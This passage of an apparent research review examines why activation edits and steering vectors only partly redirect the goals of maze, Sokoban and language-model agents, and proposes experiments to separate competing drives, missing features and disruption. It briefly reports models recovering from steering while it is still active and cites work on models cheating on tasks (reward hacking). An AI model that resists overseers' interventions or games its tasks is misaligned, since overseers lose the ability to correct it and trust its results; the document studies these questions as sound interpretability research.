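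An edit that is slightly too weak may therefore disappear completely, while a slightly stronger one takes over the plan. Edits would then succeed fully on some moves and fail completely on others, even in an agent with a single goal. The competition here is between plans, so it doesn't establish that the agent has a second drive.

To test their labels, the team edited each group of channels on 10,000 moves.

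| Channels edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent and box movement together | 88.1% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Next action, pooled over the whole grid | 99.7% |

A success here means making the agent take any alternative action, so these figures are comparable only with the second column of the 2024 results. Comparing 4.6 with 99.7 percent therefore mixes two scoring methods. Under the more generous method, the lowest rate was 13.2 percent. Switching from probes to channels raised the rate for the agent's walking direction from 20.7 to 53.2 percent. For box directions, the same switch raised the rate only from 82.5 to 86.3 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

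The two sets of results also come from different levels. Unless otherwise stated, the 2025 results use medium-difficulty levels, of which the network solves about 77 percent, while the 2024 results use hard ones. Harder levels probably contain more moves that would ruin the agent's chances, so fewer edits may succeed there. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to easier levels, and testing both kinds of edit on the same levels would show how much.

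Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the improvement to the probes, which gave weight both to path channels and to channels that merely correlate with them. Under the formula for the probe edit, if a probe adds up four channels with equal weight and only one affects behaviour, raising the reading by 20 adds 5 to each channel, so only a quarter of the change can affect behaviour. A larger edit would compensate, but it would also push the three irrelevant channels further from their natural values.

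If this explanation is right, the improvement is evidence that competing drives were not the main cause of the earlier failures. The agent's drives were the same in both experiments, yet the rate more than doubled when the researchers had a better idea of which activations to edit. Before 2025, someone could have attributed the 20.7 percent rate to conflicting motives in the agent.

### A feature that matters only on some moves

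The agent-movement channels still worked only about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels affect the agent's actions only when it isn't pushing a box, and that the test was not limited to those moves.

A fourth explanation of partial success is that the later layers don't use the feature in some states. This can apply even if the researchers identified the feature correctly, edited all of it with natural values, and faced no opposing drive. In those states, neither editing more agent-movement channels nor using a higher dose would help.

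How much of the shortfall this explains depends on how often the agent pushes. If 40 percent of moves were pushes and the edit never worked on them, an overall success rate of 53.2 percent would mean the edit worked on 89 percent of the other moves. If only 20 percent were pushes, it would have worked on 67 percent of the other moves, and its failure on the remaining third would be unexplained. Reporting success rates separately for pushes and other moves would settle this. Researchers could decide how to divide the moves before making any edits, because they can see whether the agent is pushing a box.

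One of the 2024 experiments fits the explanation. In a level with two equally good walking routes around to a single box, edits to the agent's direction consistently determined which route it took, although the same probe worked only 7.1 percent of the time on the hard levels. But a weaker edit would also be enough to change a choice between equally good routes, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of pushing.

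It is also unlikely that the two groups of channels control separate sets of moves. The rates for agent and box movement add up to 139.5 percent, so if the team scored both on the same moves, at least 39.5 percent of those moves must have responded to each edit. The network probably copies its plan for the boxes into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand. Editing the box plan could then also change where the agent walks.

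Another of their experiments also mixes different cases. When a planned path runs into a wall, negative activations spread back along it and the network abandons the path. The team made these activations positive and checked whether the neighbouring part of the plan survived. It survived in 85.1 percent of cases in channels for the distant future, but in only 48.9 percent in channels for the next few moves. They suggest that activations in the short-term channels also become negative for other reasons, such as competition from another direction, and that excluding those cases would raise the figure.

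### The highest score and the least information about goals

The 99.7 percent figure comes from editing the pooled channels, just before the network's output. The network first extracts the agent's next action from the plan and represents it at the agent's square. It then spreads that action over the whole grid in the pooled channels, which the final layers read. Editing these channels is almost the same as choosing the action directly. Researchers who overwrote the output probabilities would succeed every time but learn nothing about the agent.

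The channel for "up" is active whether the agent goes up to push a box, walk around a wall or fill in time. (The network sometimes paces back and forth early in a level, which gives it more passes to improve its plan.) An experimenter could use this channel to send the agent along any route, but would have to work out every step. When a goal edit succeeds, the agent finds the route itself. The maze agent had to find its own way to the place marked in channel 55, so even a less reliable edit to that channel revealed more about what the agent was pursuing.

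The score is still a useful check on the others. It shows that the agent could take an alternative action on nearly all the moves in the test. When the team edited the agent-movement and box-movement channels together, the edits failed on about 12 percent of moves, and impossible moves can't explain most of those failures.

However, editing features closer to the output doesn't always work better. The network derives much of its agent plan from its box plan, yet editing the agent plan worked less often than editing the box plan. Whether the remaining computation uses a feature at that moment matters more than how close the feature is to the output.

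The eight channels that mostly mark the targets are the nearest equivalent of the cheese channels in the maze, but none of the scores covers them. An edit that made the agent push boxes to a non-target square would be much better evidence about its goal than one that changed its next push.

### What the agent loses without its stored plans

Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much the agent relies on its plans when nobody redirects it. At each step, they replaced the activations of a group of channels with those the network would have computed if its memory had been blank one step earlier. This removes anything the channels had stored for longer but keeps their short-term computation.

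The solve rate fell by 57.6 percent for the 59 path channels and by 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the team also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the rate fell by 41.3 percent. So the path channels store most of what the agent needs to remember.

The paper doesn't define these percentages, but they appear to be relative to the original solve rate. Elsewhere the team describes a network that solves no levels as having dropped by 100 percent, even though the intact network solves only about 77 percent of the medium levels used here. If so, the agent would still solve roughly 33 percent of the levels without the plans stored in its path channels, and 69 percent without whatever the other channels store.

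The loss of 10.5 percent means that the path channels don't fully explain the agent's behavior. The team suspects that some of the unlabelled channels help determine which plan the agent follows, especially on harder levels, by strengthening or weakening activations in the path channels. Such a channel could restore the old plan after an edit, which would support the second reading. It might also have contributed to the low rates in 2024, when the team used only hard levels.

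Some of the agent's preferences may not be in any channel. Training penalized every step, so the agent usually takes short routes, but the path channels don't represent the length of a plan. The network extends its plans a few squares at a time, and the agent usually follows the first one to connect a box with a target. The team demonstrated this by starting the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The agent chose the longer route when both were two squares short of the target, but chose the shorter route when the longer one was three squares short and the shorter one was still two squares short.

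A search of the activations for a "prefer short routes" feature would therefore probably find nothing, because the preference comes from how fast plans grow. The preference could still make an edit fail, because a plan for a long detour might lose to a shorter one that connects first. In that case, finding more features would not bring the success rate to 100 percent.

### A second agent with the opposite pattern

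Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent, with the same number of layers and channels, for 250 million steps. It was easier to redirect when it walked than when it pushed boxes, the opposite of what Taufeeque and colleagues found.

Their levels with a short and a long solution came in two types. In the first, all the boxes and targets were in one part of the board, and the agent could walk there by either route. In the second, three boxes were next to targets, and the agent could push the fourth to its target by either route. The unedited agent chose the short route. To make it take the long one, Bush and colleagues added the probe's direction for "never" (the agent will not use this square again) to the squares on the short route. They also added the direction for the desired move to the first square of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the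 long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edits | Box's route | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The levels can explain much of the difference from the 2024 results. In the first type, the agent has to choose its route while walking, which is when its own movement plan should matter most. Both solutions also work, so redirecting the agent brings only a small penalty for extra steps. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change moves throughout ordinary hard levels, where a different move could easily keep the agent from solving the level. They also report that adding a probe's direction, as Bush and colleagues did, was not enough to redirect the agent on those levels.

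The higher rates are therefore compatible with the fourth explanation and with resistance to bad plans, since the levels largely remove these obstacles. The rates don't show that Bush and colleagues found a more complete feature. Bush and colleagues also used a different agent, so differences in training could have contributed.

Random edits of similar size often sent the agent the long way, even though it takes the short route without an edit, so the floor for judging the successes is not close to zero. The five random directions also differed so much that, for the agent's route in layer 3, at least one must have succeeded on most levels and at least one on very few. If we use random edits as the floor and assume a ceiling of 100 percent, the recovered share for box routes rises from 36 percent in layer 1 to 80 percent in layer 3.

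The floor may be high because the edit disturbs every square of the short route at every step. Any disturbance that makes those squares unattractive would send the agent the other way, whether or not it resembles the network's own representation of "never". The edit may therefore succeed through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use, which is the risk described in the third reading.

Bush and colleagues succeeded less often when they left the short route alone and edited only the start of the long one. The success rate fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's. They suggest that the agent plans its own walking mainly by avoiding certain squares. If so, the high success rates for the agent's route come more from closing the short route than from making the long one attractive, and random disturbance might also close a route.

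The squares that the edits left alone provide evidence that the edits nevertheless changed the plan. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the edit added a move only to the first square of the long route, but after four steps the probes decoded a connected path along it. The network had apparently extended the new plan by itself, as it does with its own plans. An edit that merely disrupted the network would be less likely to produce a coherent path.

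The ceiling of 100 percent is an assumption. The experimenters could measure the real ceiling by blocking the short route with a wall and counting how often the unedited agent solved the level the long way. The agent might not always respond to such a change, since in two of five examples where a wall disappeared during play, it kept its old plan and missed the new, shorter route.

### Edits that help the agent

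Bush and colleagues also edited the agent's plan in levels where its usual behaviour was a mistake. A box stood beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target were at the far end. The agent pushed the first box straight onto the near target, blocking the corridor. It normally solved none of these 200 levels, but it solved the great majority when it had extra time to plan before its first move.

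Giving the agent the right plan often made it solve the levels without the extra time. Because these edits help the agent, resistance to bad plans can't explain why some of the edits failed. Success depended strongly on the layer. In layer 2, editing the agent's planned path to lead into the corridor often worked, but editing the box's direction did no better than random edits. In layer 3, editing the box's direction worked much better than editing the agent's path.

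Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks its plans for conflicts in layer 2 or just after it. If so, the network would detect that blocking the entrance is a mistake only if the plan to enter the corridor is already present when it checks. This explanation doesn't support the simple form of any of the three readings. The agent has the same drives in both layers, but the same kind of feature works in one and fails in the other, so the failure depends on when the network uses the plan.

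### Dose, number of squares and layer

The main results used the probes' directions at their original size. Bush and colleagues then scaled the directions up and down, and found that success fell if they were too small or too large. Small directions hardly changed the plan. Bush and colleagues attribute the failures with large directions to off-distribution activations, which is the third reading. The other two readings don't easily explain why success fell with large directions, just as they don't easily explain the maze agent's response to the oversized top-right vector.

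They also varied how many squares of the long route they edited, from none to three. Editing more squares helped at low doses and hurt at high ones. The improvement at low doses supports the second reading, because each extra square removes some of the old plan or adds some of the new one. The decline at high doses again suggests too much disturbance, since each extra square is also another unnatural change. A researcher who tried extra squares at only one dose might therefore conclude that the plan was incomplete if the dose was low, or that the edit was too disruptive if it was high.

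The edit strength needed also differs between networks. Bush and colleagues had to multiply the probes' directions by four for a nine-layer version that ran through its layers once per move, and for a network without memory. A failed edit at the original strength would have been weak evidence about whether those networks used their plans.

Edits sometimes worked best in a different layer from the one where the probes were most accurate. In the nine-layer network, probes predicted box movements somewhat better from layer 8 than from layer 6, but edits to the box's route worked much better in layer 6. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network changes its box plan in layer 6 and that layer 8 merely continues to represent it. In the network without memory, edits worked very well in the first layer, although the probes were more accurate in later layers. Someone who chose the layer by probe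 accuracy could have found the right feature, edited it after the network had finished using it, and concluded that the agent hardly relied on its plan.

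## Partial and absent control in language-model agents

In agents built on language models, some edits have no effect, while others reverse nearly every decision they target. At each step in most of these agents, a program sends the model a prompt that states the task and describes the current situation. The model writes out some reasoning, then names an action.

An edit has more to override in a language-model agent than in the maze agent. The maze agent learned to seek cheese during training, so it only needed to see where the cheese was. A language-model agent gets both the goal and its location from the prompt, which repeats them at every step. The prompt and the reasoning consist of tokens (words or parts of words). Each token has its own activations in every layer, and later tokens can draw on those of earlier ones. Editing the activations of a few tokens in one layer therefore leaves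 the original goal intact in many other activations.

### Moving the goal in one layer

For *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They drew each grid in text, with one token per square, and asked the model for one move at a time. A probe on layer 15 at the end of the prompt identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly. The position it rated most likely for the goal was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids.

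The team then made pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied activations from one run into the other. They copied activations at four places in the text: the whole grid, the changed squares, the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning. At each place they tried layers 7, 15 and 23 separately. The agent's action changed in 0 of 456 runs. It also stayed the same in all 144 control runs, where both grids required the same action.

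The control runs add little evidence, because an edit with no effect passes them automatically. Copying all the layers at once did change the action, which is more informative because it shows that the copying procedure worked.

A competing drive probably does not explain the 456 failures, because the unedited agent had responded correctly to the real change in every pair the team kept. The failures fit the second reading better, since each edit left the old goal in other layers. When the team replaced the grid's activations in layer 7, later tokens could still get the old position from the layers below.

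Zero successes in 456 runs is also weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-OSS-20B has only 24 layers, so an edit in layer 23 leaves at most one layer in which later tokens could pick up the change. The runs may come from only 19 pairs of grids, since four places, three layers and two directions of copying give 24 combinations per pair. An edit that worked in one pair out of seven would still fail in all 19 about 5 percent of the time.

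Arghal and colleagues found signs of a competing drive in the unedited agent. In grids with a key but no door to unlock, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. But the prompt also explained at length how keys open doors, so the attraction may have come partly from the prompt.

### The last twelve tokens of reasoning

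Okcu and colleagues studied the same model in a grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose an action, which showed how its preference developed. They trained a readout on the last twelve or so tokens before each interruption to predict how settled the model was on an action. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, where 1 would be perfect. Much of this correlation may reflect progress through the reasoning, since a baseline using only the text's length reached 0.64.

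Yet adding a direction for a particular action at these tokens succeeded only 3.6 percent of the time, no better than adding a random direction. Replacing a small subspace of the activations with a donor's never produced the intended action, and even replacing all the activations produced it in only 20.8 percent of cases.

Okcu and colleagues caution that this does not show the representation is causally irrelevant. They tested only certain layers, directions and subspaces, and they had no direction already known to steer this model. Without one, a failure could mean that the representation has no influence on the action, that the direction was wrong, or that the method was too weak. The readout also predicted the model's confidence rather than its preferred action, so even a perfect readout might not show how to steer the model toward a particular action.

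Editing the written reasoning worked much better. The team combined the prompt from one decision with the first 90 percent of the reasoning from a second decision that had led to a different action. The model then preferred the second decision's action in 68.9 percent of cases. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning moved the model to the intended action in only 1.0 percent of cases.

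The model also often switched to its second choice after a single sentence saying that this choice was correct. It always switched when the action it would eventually have taken had a probability below 0.7, and it switched 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6 percent of cases.

These results favour the second reading. The full reasoning typically ran to about 1,500 tokens, so editing twelve of them leaves a lot of text that points to the original action. The model can attend to that text whenever it produces another token.

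### Returning to the task during an edit

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied whether models can recover from steering while it is still active. They asked chat models to explain things, such as how to calculate probabilities, and steered them towards an unrelated concept at every token of the answer. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

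Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 percent of steered responses, compared with less than 1 percent for four smaller models. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. The 3.8 percent figure includes only explicit restarts, not answers that drifted back to the question without comment.

To find out what triggers a restart, the team gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. The model tried to correct itself in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, more often than the steered model in the matching comparison. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger an attempt, without the model detecting any steering. About 95 percent of these attempts succeeded, compared with about half when steering was active.

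The corrected text then helped keep the steered model on topic. Its continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no earlier text to build on, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own corrections. Having relevant text to continue therefore explains about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may explain some of the rest, or the model may have been counteracting the edit in some other way.

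The recovery fits the second reading, because the steering left the original question in the prompt unedited. Another result fits competing drives. When the team added an instruction to get back on track after going off-topic, the rate of successful restarts rose from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. The instruction did not repeat the question, so it seems to have strengthened a tendency that opposed the edit, although McKenzie and colleagues note that it may just have made the model more likely to write phrases that announce a restart.

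An agent that writes long reasoning has many chances to recover in this way. Even if it doesn't recover, its next prompt restates the original goal, so experimenters may have to repeat an edit at every step to keep it effective.

### Trust in a faulty calculator

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested whether agents accept wrong results from their tools. In one experiment, agents ran code to solve arithmetic problems, and the researchers secretly changed the numbers the code returned. Across 14 models, the agents gave the altered number as their answer 35.5 percent of the time when the changes were relatively small.

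In three of the models, probes distinguished correct from altered results almost perfectly. The researchers used the average difference in activations between the two as a steering direction. Adding it generally made the agents adopt fewer wrong numbers, but accuracy improved much less. At a low dose, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer wrong numbers and gave more correct answers, but the other two models showed no similar gain in accuracy. At the highest dose, all three became less accurate even when the tool was right.

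An agent that rejects a wrong number must still find the right one, so counting only rejections would make the edit look more successful than it was. Without the tool, the three models solved between 66 and 85 percent of the problems. An edit that made them rely on their own arithmetic should therefore have brought their accuracy close to those levels.

The losses at high doses suggest off-distribution activations, but an edit that worked as intended could also lower accuracy. An agent that distrusted every result would reject correct ones too, and its accuracy would fall to what it could achieve without the tool. Accuracy below that level would be better evidence that the edit had damaged the model.

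The unedited agents also show signs of a competing drive to trust tools. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong number, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in at least 87.9 percent of cases and included the correct value in at least 64.2 percent. Six models adopted wrong numbers from the code tool 40.2 percent of the time, but only 1.8 percent when the user supplied them. Yang and colleagues note that these conditions also differed in whether the models could use the tool, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of trust.

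### A decision that one number controls

An edit at a single token can also work very well. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask unnecessary questions. Each agent saw a short request, such as to send the draft addressed to Sam, and a list of three items, and had to either act on one item or ask for clarification. The study required models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted when the request was clear, and only five of thirteen model families qualified.

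A probe was trained to predict whether the agent would ask a question. Changing the activations along the probe's direction at the last token before the reply turned 72 to 100 percent of the unnecessary questions into correct actions, depending on the family. Random directions changed at most one case in 74.

The successful edit was larger than one that would imitate a normal decision to act. On a scale where the probe's reading averages −1 when the agent asks and +1 when it acts, the edit set the reading to +3. Setting it to +1 changed only 12 to 20 percent of cases in four families, and 75 percent in the fifth. The smaller edit could have been less effective because unedited activations elsewhere still favoured asking, or the larger edit could have worked by creating an unnatural state. General disruption is unlikely to explain the larger edit's success, because the agent still had to choose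 the right item.

Another probe showed that in four families the agent represented the request as clear even when it asked a question. Changing this representation had no effect in either direction. The representation seems to have been a correctly identified feature that the network was not using for this decision, like the agent-movement channels in Sokoban during a push.

The edit had little to control, which helps explain its success. The agent made a single choice between asking and acting, and the edit came just before its reply, so no long reasoning text came in between that could have restored the original decision. This is closer to editing the next-action channels in Sokoban than to giving an agent a new goal.

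Agents are harder to control over longer tasks. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu et al., 2026) tests whether agents correctly choose to use a tool, ask for information or decline, and whether they then succeed in the following turn. With Qwen3-8B, one steering method did slightly better than a written instruction on the first decision (42.0 against 40.5 percent) but worse on the follow-up (16.25 against 24.5 percent). Scoring only the first decision would have favoured the method that was less useful over the whole task.

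### Inputs that move the wrong way

Most large studies of steering vectors use models that answer questions, not agents, but they show that an average effect can hide large differences between inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) measured how the model's response to each input changed as the steering strength increased. In several of the 40 datasets, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on almost half the inputs. In some datasets, the responses formed two separate clusters, sometimes with one moving in the wrong direction.

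The inputs were multiple-choice questions, and part of the variation in steering came from the answer labels. The researchers had made A and B the intended answer equally often, but steering worked better towards A in some datasets and towards B in others. They suspect that the vectors had captured something other than the intended behaviour. If so, some failures come from editing the wrong feature, and the successes are weaker evidence that the researchers had found the right one.

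*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found little benefit from changing the training prompts. Seven kinds of prompt produced vectors for the same behaviour that worked about equally well, even though their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 (nearly at right angles) to 0.86. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that a single direction is often a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. This is a version of the second reading in which more examples would not find the missing part.

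Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested whether the activations used to make a steering vector can predict how well it works. They divided the distance between the average activations with and without a behaviour by the spread within each group. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the effect of steering.

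They then created artificial activations with a known true feature direction. The same ratio closely tracked the cosine similarity between the true direction and the one they recovered. If that similarity is 0.6, adding one unit of the recovered direction moves the activations 0.6 units along the true direction and 0.8 units at right angles to it. Adding more of the recovered direction increases both movements. The Sokoban probes that gave weight to irrelevant channels had the same problem. The result supports the second reading, but the artificial data had a single true direction by design, and real behaviours may not have one.

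In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) distinguished two kinds of failure in 1.4 million steered responses from three small language models. Some responses did not show the intended concept, and others no longer answered the prompt coherently. As steering strength increased, the first kind became less common and the second more common, so the success rate rose and then fell. Averaged over all strengths, the success rate ranged from 10.7 to 23.2 percent, depending on the model and method.

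The best dose varied widely between concepts. A fixed dose can therefore be too weak for one concept and disruptive for another, even if their directions are equally good. The incoherent responses favour the third reading, while the responses without the concept are compatible with a weak edit, a competing drive or an incomplete feature. Fan and colleagues could often predict the outcome from the activations at the first few tokens, with an F1 score of about 0.7 out of 1 on concepts they had not used for training. Much of the variation therefore depends on measurable differences in how the edit spreads through the network.

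## Experiments that tell the three readings apart

The same success rate can be consistent with all three readings, so researchers have to change something else, such as the position of the real goal, and compare the result with what each reading predicts.

### Three ways to get 69 percent

A simple model shows how this works. It is only an illustration, and none of its numbers come from a real agent. In each environment, a rival option has a lead, called the margin, over the place where researchers want to send the agent. The edit gives that place a push, and the agent goes there if the push is larger than the margin. Margins vary between environments and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so

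success rate = Φ((push − average margin) / 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average. Φ(0.5) is about 69 percent and Φ(1.25) about 89 percent.

All three readings can produce an edit that succeeds 69 percent of the time. Suppose the real goal always gives a push of 3. With competing drives, the researchers have found every goal feature and their edit gives the full push of 3, but the rival is strong, with an average margin of 2. With missing features, the average margin is 0.5, but the researchers have found half of the features and their edit gives a push of 1.5. With disruption, the average margin is 0.5 and the push is 3, but the edit's unnatural activations break the later layers' processing in 22.7 percent of environments.

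Moving the real goal changes all of each agent's goal features without the disruption caused by editing. Resampling the known features from a run with the goal at the target also avoids that disruption, but it leaves any unidentified features unchanged.

| Experiment | Competing drives | Missing features | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16% | 40% | 40% |
| Handmade edit to the known features | 69% | 69% | 69% |
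| Resampling the known features | 69% | 69% | 89% |
| Moving the real goal | 69% | 89% | 89% |

Researchers need both experiments. Moving the goal doesn't separate missing features from disruption, and resampling doesn't separate missing features from competing drives.

Running every experiment in the same environments also helps. If drives compete, the model predicts that the edit and the real goal will succeed in the same 69 of 100 environments. If the two rates matched by coincidence and the outcomes were unrelated, the two would succeed together in only about 48.

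### Dividing up the shortfall

Real failures may have several causes at once. Let E be the edit's success rate, R the rate when researchers resample the known features, and C the ceiling, all in percent. Then

100 − E = (100 − C) + (C − R) + (R − E)

In 100 − C percent of environments, the agent doesn't follow even the real goal, either because of a rival or because it can't get there. C − R is the shortfall that remains when the known features have natural activations, which suggests that some features are missing. R − E is the further loss from replacing those natural activations with a handmade edit, which suggests that the edit causes disruption.

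For example, if E is 55, R is 69 and C is 89, the shortfall of 45 splits into parts of 11, 20 and 14. Missing features account for the largest part, 20, so looking for more features would be a better next step than refining the edit. The model gives roughly these rates when an edit covers half the features and breaks processing in 20 percent of environments.

Estimating these differences precisely takes a lot of data. If each rate were measured in a separate set of 100 environments, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 13 percentage points for R − E and 11 for C − R. Using the same environments for all three rates would usually reduce both margins.

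The causes also interact, so their effects are not fixed. In the example, disruption lowers the success rate by 14 points because it can spoil only edits that would otherwise have worked. If the edit covered all the features, the same 20 percent disruption would lower the rate by 18 points. Missing half the features lowers it by 20 points when the average margin is 0.5, but by only 3 when the margin is −2, because the agent then goes to the target 84 percent of the time without any edit. An incomplete edit can therefore look almost perfect in easy environments.

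R − E can be negative. If the researchers doubled the dose in the half of the features they had found, and this disrupted nothing, the push would rise to 3 and the edit would succeed 89 percent of the time, as often as the real goal. Resampling would still give 69 percent, so the accounting would be 11 = 11 + 20 − 20. The edit would match the real goal only because an unnaturally large dose made up for the missing features. A dose that was too weak would make R − E positive even without any disruption.

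Resampling can still combine natural values in ways the network never produces, as Grant and colleagues show. Any failures this caused would lower R and be wrongly attributed to missing features. A donor run in the same environment, with only the goal moved, should reduce this risk. But the unedited features may still mark the old goal. In the model, if the old goal lay in the rival's direction and these features pushed towards it with a strength of 1.5, they would cancel the edit's push. The success rate would then fall to 40 percent, the same as with no edit. Researchers should therefore report whether the old goal was still present.

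C − R can also be large when the researchers have identified a feature correctly but the network doesn't use it for some decisions. For example, the Sokoban network doesn't use its agent-movement channels during a push.

Finally, C can be below 100 percent without any rival. Bush and colleagues tested their Sokoban agent on levels where it had to avoid blocking a corridor. It solved at least half the levels without extra time to plan when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps before its first move to do as well when the corridor was 14 squares long. Its drives presumably didn't change during those steps, so the extra successes came from better planning.

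Taufeeque and colleagues found another way to improve planning. Their network, trained on 10×10 boards, failed a 16×16 level with a zigzag route, but solved it when they multiplied plan-extending weights by 1.2. If changes like these raise C, the agent's failures were at least partly due to inability.

### Four more tests

Other experiments can check the accounting or partly replace it when resampling is impractical. The table shows the model's predictions for the same three agents.

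| Test | Competing drives | Missing features | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the dose by a third | 50% | 60% | 73% |
| Add all remaining goal features | 69% | 89% | 69% |
| Count only environments with margins from 0 to 1 | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Move the real goal and add a random edit | 69% | 89% | 69% |

The 73 percent assumes that the smaller dose breaks processing in only 5 percent of environments.

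Changing the dose mainly tests for disruption. If a smaller dose works better, the original dose was disrupting the agent. If a larger dose works better, the result is harder to interpret, because the edit could now be overriding a competing drive or making up for missing features. In the competing-drives agent, doubling the dose would raise the success rate to 98 percent if it caused no disruption, although the success rate with the real goal is only 69 percent.

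*Why Steering Works* describes a similar model for language models, with a push towards a target and a loss of function at high doses. It compares two answers to the same prompt, one with the target quality and one with its opposite. The preference is the log-odds of the first answer over the second, and the model predicts

preference = (αm + β) × D(m) + b

where m is the dose, α measures how well the edit's direction matches the target quality, and β and b are constants. D(m) falls towards zero as the edit takes the activations out of their usual region. The study measures the language model's competence separately, by the total probability of the two answers.

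In two language models, preference rose roughly in proportion to small doses and then levelled off. Competence was highest near a dose of zero and declined as the dose grew in either direction. The fitted curves explained more than 95 percent of the variation in most cases. But each preference curve has up to nine free parameters, so the close fit is only weak evidence that leaving the usual region causes the decline.

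Measuring the agent's competence separately is useful when testing goal edits. In a maze, researchers could record how often an edited agent walks into walls as well as how often it reaches the target. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) similarly plots how often a language model cheats on its tasks and how often it solves them against the average size of the edit. However, it measures edit size on only five tasks per setting, while the two rates come from the full set of runs.

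The safe dose also depends on the shape of the natural activations. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested this with artificial data lying on surfaces of different curvature. Straight-line edits moved farther from the data as the dose increased, and on strongly curved surfaces they failed abruptly while curved edits remained stable. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly found that, in a language model that predicts numbers, straight-line edits gave predictions far from the intended distribution, while edits that followed the natural activations stayed closer to it. If researchers have no suitable donor for resampling, they could compare a straight edit with a curved one to estimate how much harm the disruption does.

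Adding more features to an intervention can test whether the original set was missing any, provided the total change in activation stays the same. For example, setting one activation to +0.5 in each of the maze agent's eleven channels would give the same total as setting a single activation to +5.5. If the eleven small changes worked better, a larger total could not explain the improvement.

Disruption is easiest to detect in the easiest environments, where the rival's lead is small. Neither a competing drive nor a missing feature should cause many failures there, but a broken network may still fail. If the agent goes straight to the old goal or to a rival after a failed edit, the later layers are probably still working, while wandering or walking into walls suggests damage.

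A random edit of the same size usually provides the floor. Researchers can also test for disruption by applying this random edit while the real goal is at the target. In the model, it lowers the disruption agent's success rate from 89 to 69 percent and leaves the other two agents' rates unchanged. But random edits may understate the damage, because the later layers may not respond to most random directions while responding strongly to the edited one.

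### Applying the tests to the maze and Sokoban agents

Nobody has published E, R and C for any of these agents on a single measure, but existing tests support some readings more than others.

| Test | Maze agent, Mini and colleagues | Sokoban agent, Taufeeque and colleagues | Sokoban agent, Bush and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the real goal | Stronger effect than any edit | No matching test | Only a few examples with changed walls |
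| Resample the known features | Different walls and a different measure | Not used to redirect the agent | Not used to redirect the agent |
| Vary the dose | Tuned by hand | Tuned for the probes | Success rose, then fell |
| Add features | Small improvement | Almost none from adding agent channels to box channels | More squares helped only at low doses |
| Map the failures | More failures far from the corner route | Box edits seemed to fail when they would get a box stuck | Varied with the layer and the type of level |
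| Random edits | Other channels, in resampling only | None among the main results | Sometimes worked, with large variation |

In the maze, the shortfall probably has more than one cause. Some of it must come from the edit, since real cheese worked better. But the mouse sometimes failed with real cheese too, which suggests that a rival goal or a lack of ability explains another part. The published averages don't show how large each part is.

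After failed edits, the mouse usually went to the top-right corner. This is evidence against severe disruption, because a badly damaged network would be unlikely to steer it there so reliably.

The most useful missing experiment would be to resample activations from the same maze with the cheese moved. If Mini and colleagues measured path probability with this resampling, with the handmade edit, and with real cheese, all in the same mazes, they could calculate all three parts of the shortfall. They could also put real cheese at the target and set an activation to +5.5 in a channel that doesn't track the cheese. If the mouse then reached the cheese less often than without the edit, the size of the edit would be disrupting the mouse's behavior.

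The researchers could test whether the mouse missed the cheese because a rival goal drew it to the corner or because it couldn't navigate to the cheese. They could use their maze editor to wall off the route to the corner just beyond the decision square. If the mouse then reached the cheese at the end of a long, branching path, that would show it could navigate there, and the corner's pull would be the more likely reason it had failed before.

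In the Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the 2024 probe edits to the agent's walking direction rarely worked, and the evidence favours poorly identified features as the main reason. Editing the agent-movement channels directly worked much better, although those tests used easier levels.

Missing agent-movement features are unlikely to explain most failures of the box-movement edits, because adding the agent-movement channels made almost no difference. The agent's apparent resistance to getting boxes stuck may explain some of these failures.

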